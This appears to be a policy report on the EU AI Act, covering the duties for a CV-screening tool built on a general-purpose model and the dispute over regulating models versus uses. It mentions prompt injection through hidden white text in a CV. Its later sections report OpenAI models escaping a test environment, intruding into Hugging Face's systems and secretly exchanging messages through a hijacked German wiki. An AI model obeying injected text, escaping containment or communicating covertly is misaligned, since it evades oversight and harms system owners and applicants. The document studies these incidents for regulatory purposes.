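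The tool passes overall, where the interval ends at 10.1%, and on sex, where the gap is 1 point and the interval ends at 4.2. It fails on age, where the gap is 9 points and the interval runs from 3.7 to 14.3, and a firm that reported only the overall figure would have missed this failure.

Suppose the firm removes graduation dates from the CVs, tests again on fresh applications, and finds a miss rate of 9% for older applicants and 7% for younger ones. With 200 older applicants in the sample, the tool would still fail, because the upper end of the interval for that 2-point gap is 6.3 points. With 600, the upper end would fall to 4.8 points and the tool would pass. The firm should therefore work out how many applicants it needs from each group before it collects the data.

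The Act sets no maximum error rate or gap between groups. The firm chooses both limits and must be able to defend them, but a tool that stays within them could still break discrimination law. Article 10 also requires the test data to suit the people and setting for which the firm intends the system, so results for software engineers in Ireland are poor evidence about nurses in Poland.

Testing for bias by ethnicity or disability is also difficult because EU data protection law restricts the use of data on either. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in July, allows such use when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias and when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The firm must protect the data, give no other party access to it and delete it after correcting the bias. The firm would be prudent to keep the ethnicity labels on its own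 servers, send the laboratory the CVs without them, and match the labels to the rankings afterwards.

Article 60 also allows the firm to test the tool in real-world conditions before launch, for instance by running it alongside human recruiters. Normally, the authorities must approve the testing plan and the applicants must give informed consent.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy figures in the instructions for use, so an employer should be able to see the miss rate before buying.

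To check robustness, the firm could submit the same CV several times and in several file formats. Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, and an applicant's rank should not depend on whether the CV arrived as a PDF. Cybersecurity under Article 15 includes attacks that use manipulated inputs, such as white text hidden in a CV that instructs the model to rank the applicant first. The laboratory will have tested the model against hostile prompts in general, but only the firm can test whether hidden text works against its own instructions and filters. The amended Article 42 treats the tool as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets its conditions.

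### Conformity assessment without an outside examiner

Before selling the tool, the firm must show under Article 43 that the tool meets the requirements. For most Annex III systems, including those for hiring, the firm does this itself through a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, confirms that it built the tool as documented, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. It also registers the tool in the EU database.

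Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside examiner, called a notified body, according to recital 43 of the amending law. The provider of a biometric system may choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards, but otherwise needs a notified body. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that product law already requires, with the Act's requirements added.

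A hiring tool can therefore reach the market without independent testing, whereas a laboratory that has signed the Code of Practice must normally bring in external evaluators for its model. The firm's test plan and raw results are the main evidence an authority could examine later.

Harmonised standards would give the firm a stronger basis because they carry a presumption of conformity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, and that the bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The firm can use that standard to organise its work, but it has no harmonised standard for measuring accuracy or bias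 in a ranking tool.

### After the sale

Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027.

The plan should address a gap in hiring data. Employers learn how the people they hired turned out, but rarely learn anything about the applicants the tool ranked low. The firm could ask employers to have recruiters review a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the scores. This review can reveal a rise in the miss rate for older applicants from 9% to 14%, which records of successful hires will not show. The firm must also report serious incidents, which can include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so it may have to report evidence of discrimination as well as update the software.

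A new version of the laboratory's model can also make the firm's earlier assessment out of date. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A change of model would qualify if the firm did not plan for it and it affects compliance. Even if the change does not qualify, the firm measured its error rates with the previous model, so they may not apply to the updated system.

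Employers must also follow the tool's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and inform workers and applicants. Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV tool must therefore carry out this assessment before first use, while a supermarket chain that buys it for the same purpose does not have to.

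The assessment covers how and how often the council will use the tool, whom it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. Under the amended Article 27, the council may reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment. It may also rely on the firm's work where it applies, but the firm does not know how many of the council's applicants are over 50 or whether its recruiters ever look beyond the first ten names.

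### The same model in an office assistant

Now suppose the firm uses the same model in an assistant that drafts emails, summarises meetings and edits documents. All its materials clearly exclude hiring and the other Annex III uses. The laboratory's evaluation of the model does not change, but most of the firm's duties no longer apply.

| Task | Who does it | CV-ranking tool | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
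| Evaluate the model for systemic risk | Laboratory | Required | Required |
| Supply Annex XII documentation | Laboratory | Required | Required |
| Test performance and error rates across groups | Software firm | Required | Not required |
| Test resistance to hidden instructions | Software firm | Required | Not required |
| Assess conformity before sale | Software firm | Required | Not required |
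| Monitor performance after sale | Software firm, with employers' data | Required | Not required |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Public bodies and some private deployers | Required | Not required |

The firm must still tell users that they are dealing with AI where this is not obvious, and mark synthetic content where Article 50 requires it. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have adequate safeguards. If the assistant can generate images, the firm needs to test its safeguards by trying to get round them, since it can hardly know otherwise that they are adequate.

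Such light treatment is normal under the Act. The European Commission estimated when preparing its original proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. It is disputed whether light treatment is right for assistants built on the most capable models.

Under Article 25(1), another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that gives an AI assistant standing instructions to score every job application has probably changed the assistant's purpose in this way. The employer would then have to carry out the risk management, testing and conformity assessment itself.

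The answer is less clear when one recruiter pastes in ten CVs and asks for the best three. That may be misuse by an employee rather than a new purpose set by the company. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could resolve this question.

An employer in this position may get little help from the original provider. The amended Article 25(2) requires that provider to share documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A firm that uses this exclusion to keep its assistant out of the high-risk class therefore also doesn't have to help a customer that ignores the exclusion.

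### When the duties apply

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III), including the CV tool |
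| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older systems intended for public authorities |

Article 25 follows the same timetable, so the firm has no right under the Act to a written agreement with the laboratory until December 2027, though it can request one. Article 53 already requires the laboratory to supply documentation.

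A CV-screening tool that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, unless the firm intends it for public authorities. The European Parliament and Council use the date when the first unit of the same type and model reached the market, so units of an unchanged tool sold later are also exempt. This exemption may not last long for software built on a general-purpose model, because laboratories regularly retire old versions and replacing the model would be hard to present as a minor change.

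### Who supervises

Because the firm and the laboratory are separate companies, national market surveillance authorities supervise the firm's CV tool, and the AI Office supervises only the model. If the tool discriminates against older applicants and nobody can tell whether the model or the firm's scoring scheme caused it, the national authorities and the AI Office will have to cooperate.

If the laboratory built the CV tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. Under the amended Article 75, the Office has exclusive responsibility for a system based on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both. It is also responsible for AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines designated under EU law.

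The rule for companies that make both the model and the system has exceptions, though hiring is not one of them. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose fines, and it receives reports of serious incidents. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months. An employer that buys the laboratory's tool remains under national supervision, so the AI Office would examine how the laboratory tested the ranking, while a national authority would still examine how the employer used it.

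## The dispute over which level should carry the obligations

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no duties for models. It regulated AI systems by their intended purpose, as EU product safety law does for products. It classed a hiring tool as high-risk, for example, and treated the model inside it only as a component.

Systems without any particular purpose did not fit this scheme. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made a proposal that still tied obligations to use. It would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. A provider could have avoided these requirements by excluding all such uses in good faith.

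The European Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 went further and put duties on "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, regardless of their use. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test the model throughout its development and register it in an EU database. The text set no compute threshold, so small developers would have had the same duties as large ones. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) attributes the turn towards models to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. That explains the Parliament's text better than the Council's, which governments had begun drafting before then.

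In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They argued in a joint paper that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems rather than in the technology. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with no sanctions at first. Binding rules would also have raised costs for Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which both developed such models.

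In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on the Act's two tiers, which require documentation for all general-purpose models and evaluation only for those with systemic risk. The three governments kept a code of practice as the main way to comply, and the Parliament got binding duties and fines to back it.

### The case for regulating uses

The three governments' argument works well for the hiring tool, because the tool's treatment of older applicants depends on much more than the model, but it works badly when someone can cause harm without a product built on the model. If someone uses a model to plan an attack, for example, there are no instructions for use and no one will carry out a conformity assessment.

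Carey adds that training compute is a poor proxy for risk. He argues that a model trained with less than 10^25 operations could be dangerous inside critical infrastructure, while a larger one might pose no systemic risk. The Act already addresses his infrastructure example, because an AI safety component in a power grid is high-risk under Annex III regardless of the model's size.

He has a better point about computing power at run time. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. If a provider reached leading performance this way with 5 × 10^24 training operations, its model would not be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission would have to designate it individually. In defence of the threshold, a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can only test capabilities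 afterwards.

Because the threshold is fixed, it also soon covers models well behind the leaders. Carey cites a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold every 17 to 20 months. By his count, about 25 models had crossed the threshold by 2025.

Another objection is that model rules burden developers regardless of what their models are for. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the third draft of the Code of Practice, called two of the draft's risk categories problematic and raised concerns about the effect on smaller actors. This objection is fairly weak against the evaluation duty in Article 55. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an illustrative €2 an hour, one training run would cost €14 million, and a company that can pay for that can probably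 pay to test the result. The objection was stronger against the Parliament's 2023 text.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) also summarises a practical argument from Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy. Leicht argues that countries without leading developers cannot bind companies that the US government treats as a strategic asset, and should concentrate on how people deploy those companies' models. He regards the EU's difficulties with the Act as evidence.

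The influence of EU rules outside the EU depends partly on what developers must change to comply. Schwab and colleagues cite one author who expects developers to sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which would leave users in other countries no safer. Another expects the Code's safety measures to spread because they change the model itself, and a separate European version would cost too much. If the second forecast is right, model-level duties give the EU more influence than Leicht suggests, but only over companies that want to keep selling in the EU.

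### The case for regulating models

Schwab and colleagues explain that a model might need its own duties because its capabilities arise in training, pass to every system built on it, and are not visible from any single application. Recital 101 of the Act likewise gives model providers a particular responsibility along the value chain.

Access is part of the argument, because tests for dangerous capabilities work best on a version of the model with few or no safeguards, and laboratories rarely give customers that version. Even if they did, customers would waste effort by repeating one another's tests. If 500 firms built on one model and each spent 20 working days (the Code's example period) on the same evaluation, they would spend 10,000 working days measuring the same thing.

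Few of those firms could fix the flaws they found. If a model tends to obey instructions hidden in documents, a hiring tool, an email assistant and a program that summarises medical records may inherit the weakness. Each firm can add a filter or change supplier, but only the laboratory can retrain the model for everyone.

The European Parliament took this side in 2023, and small firms have an obvious interest in it. In *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, emphasises the model provider's duties to secure its model and report serious incidents. It also insists that a company's report on itself does not count as verification.

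The best reply is that a laboratory cannot test for settings it does not know about. Carey adds that laboratories left to define systemic risk will favour risks that technical tests can measure. He points out that the third draft of the Code moved risks to fundamental rights from the risks providers had to assess to a list they could consider. The final Code does require signatories to look for such risks, but discrimination is not among the four risks it specifies.

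Models that anyone can download complicate both positions. The Alliance notes that Chinese open models now come close to the leading American systems, and that users can remove their safeguards. After release, the developer cannot monitor or recall copies, so duties that apply then lose much of their value. Evaluation before release becomes more important, because no one can withhold the model afterward.

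Much of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind. Discrimination in hiring is a good reason to regulate uses, and help with biological weapons is a good reason to regulate models. The two approaches conflict mainly over products that become dangerous only when a capable model is combined with a particular set of tools.

### Carey's blind spot

Carey's main criticism concerns those products. He argues that the Act recognises systemic risk in models but places no matching duty on the systems built from them unless their use is high-risk. A system can therefore count as minimal risk and still carry its model's systemic risk. He calls this a "blind spot" and warns that companies could exploit it by putting powerful models into products outside the high-risk list.

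A security firm might sell an automated tool that finds weaknesses in office networks. The tool runs on another company's systemic-risk model, can use scanning software and works unattended. Annex III does not list this use, so the Act does not require the firm to test what the tool might do beyond the customer's network. But if the model's provider has signed the Code, it must assess four risks, including large-scale cyberattack.

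Carey wrote while the Code was still in draft. The final version narrows the gap because it requires signatories to test with the tools they plan for or know about. If the laboratory sells its own security agent, its tests should cover something close to the firm's product. The remaining gap is mostly other companies' products that the laboratory does not know about and that have unusual tools or freedom to act.

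Carey overstates the problem when he says that any system built on a systemic-risk model is "necessarily imbued" with that risk. A program that only translates restaurant menus, with no tools and a fixed output format, exposes very little of what its model can do. A duty on every system that contains a systemic-risk model would therefore fall on many harmless products. A system's tools and autonomy would be better criteria for deciding whether the duty applies.

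He is cautious about remedies, warning that more duties for downstream companies could burden smaller firms disproportionately and scatter risk management across so many companies that nobody could keep it consistent. A less burdensome option, which the Act does not include, would be to require those companies to tell the laboratory which tools they give the model and how independently it runs. The security firm would fill in a form, and the laboratory, which already has the staff and the unfiltered model, would have to consider that use in its next evaluation.

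### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and intruded into Hugging Face's systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased OpenAI model. Whether a model has been released matters a great deal under the Act.

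| Element of the incident | Model-level rules | Use-based rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Evaluation, security and incident reporting apply | No high-risk duties |
| The unreleased model | Disputed | No high-risk duties |
| The intrusion | Reportable to the AI Office, at least because of Sol's part in it | Not reportable, because no high-risk system was involved |

The high-risk rules would not have applied, even if they had already been in force. OpenAI was testing its own models, had no customer for the test, and was not pursuing any use listed in Annex III. A regulator with only those rules would have had to rely on other laws, such as those against computer intrusion.

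In the case of the hijacked German wiki, the model rules covered more than the system rules did, partly by luck. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI said an unreleased model was chiefly responsible. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 did not apply. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

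The Commission has not ruled that argument out. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including testing of this kind, "might" count as placing the model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not give companies legal certainty.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, takes a broader view, arguing that a laboratory places a general-purpose model on the market, within the meaning of recital 97, once it builds the model into an internal system with the necessary tools and permissions. Apollo makes an exception for models that a laboratory trains and uses solely for scientific research and development. OpenAI could try to claim that exception for a research model, so even this reading might not have settled the case.

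Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a corporate blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI also informed the AI Office, as Herbosch notes, so the complaint is about the EU's dependence on the company rather than secrecy. Benifei told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He does not conclude that the duties belong elsewhere. The July amendment commits the Commission to giving the Office adequate staff and money, according to a European Parliament summary.

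Money will not help if the provider fails to detect an incident, or if the reporting rules do not count it as one. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reports that outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. It was also unclear whether any of the Code's reporting deadlines applied, because there was no measurable damage.

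The Hugging Face case is good evidence that the developer should carry the duties, since no downstream company was involved, and that those duties should not depend on a model's release.

### What other jurisdictions chose

Few governments have followed the EU in regulating models. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over AI policy but host no leading developer. They counted a developer as leading if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. France and Canada qualified because Mistral AI and Cohere fall below that threshold.

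The researchers read the primary texts, from binding laws to strategies and draft bills, and coded each provision for assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions with monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when a duty was confirmed absent, to distinguish this from missing data. Local experts helped check the findings. The paper is a working draft, with data up to 30 July 2026.

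Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The duties that do exist usually fall on deployers, buyers, platforms and companies that a regulator already supervised for other reasons. Prohibitions concern uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

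Most of these governments have therefore adopted only the use-based half of the EU's approach, or neither half. They did not necessarily judge the use-based half to be better, since a country with no leading developer can easily regulate its own banks and employers but has little power over a laboratory in California. By the study's definition, the EU has no leading developer either, but it regulates models anyway, probably because its market is too large for most laboratories to give up.

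The sample also leaves out the places where developers are easiest to reach, including California, New York and Illinois. All three states require developers of leading models to report certain incidents, as Arnold and Llerena describe. The pattern within the sample could change too, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for providers.

### Proposals from 2026

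Since the summer's incidents, the debate in Brussels has shifted from whether duties should apply to models or their uses to when those duties should begin. Lagodinsky told MLex that risk arises when a technology becomes available, not when a company offers it to the public. He says the Act needs updating if the testing exemption turns out to cover escaped models. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that scientific advisers also want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

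Arnold and Llerena make a similar case for US law. Laboratories will often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reports on unreleased models, because companies are tempted to rush their assessments when the deadline is tied to release. In the EU, this would mean no longer tying the evaluation duty to placing a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around that concept, so the change would be large.

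The Commission sees no need for it. Officials told Soares that the duties already apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, and a spokesperson said the EU has "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The Commission's reading of the duties is sensible for a model that eventually goes on sale, but it is harder to apply to one that never does, and ordering a company to withdraw such a model from the market would achieve nothing.

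Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict models' access to the internet until the provider fixes a safety problem. Such an order would target what the model can reach rather than its weights or intended purpose. It would suit agents, whose danger depends heavily on their tools, and could apply to both a laboratory's test environment and a customer's product.

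Other proposals concern agents that work together. Critics writing for Tech Policy Press object that the Commission, in its draft guidance on serious incidents, assumes a single agent failing on a single occasion. In the wiki case, by contrast, the agents produced roughly 18,000 posts, and the cause for concern was the exchange as a whole. But the guidance implements Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems, so a revised version would not cover OpenAI's agents unless the Commission made the same change to the reporting rules for models.

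Several members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law's protection of people and businesses when companies' experiments cause harm. Benifei wants new liability legislation, after the Commission withdrew an earlier proposal. Liability rules could compensate a victim without first settling whether the model or the system was at fault, but they would still have to deal with escapes. Gori notes that under the existing Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. A court would then have to decide whether not wanting the escape is enough or the company must show what it did to prevent one.
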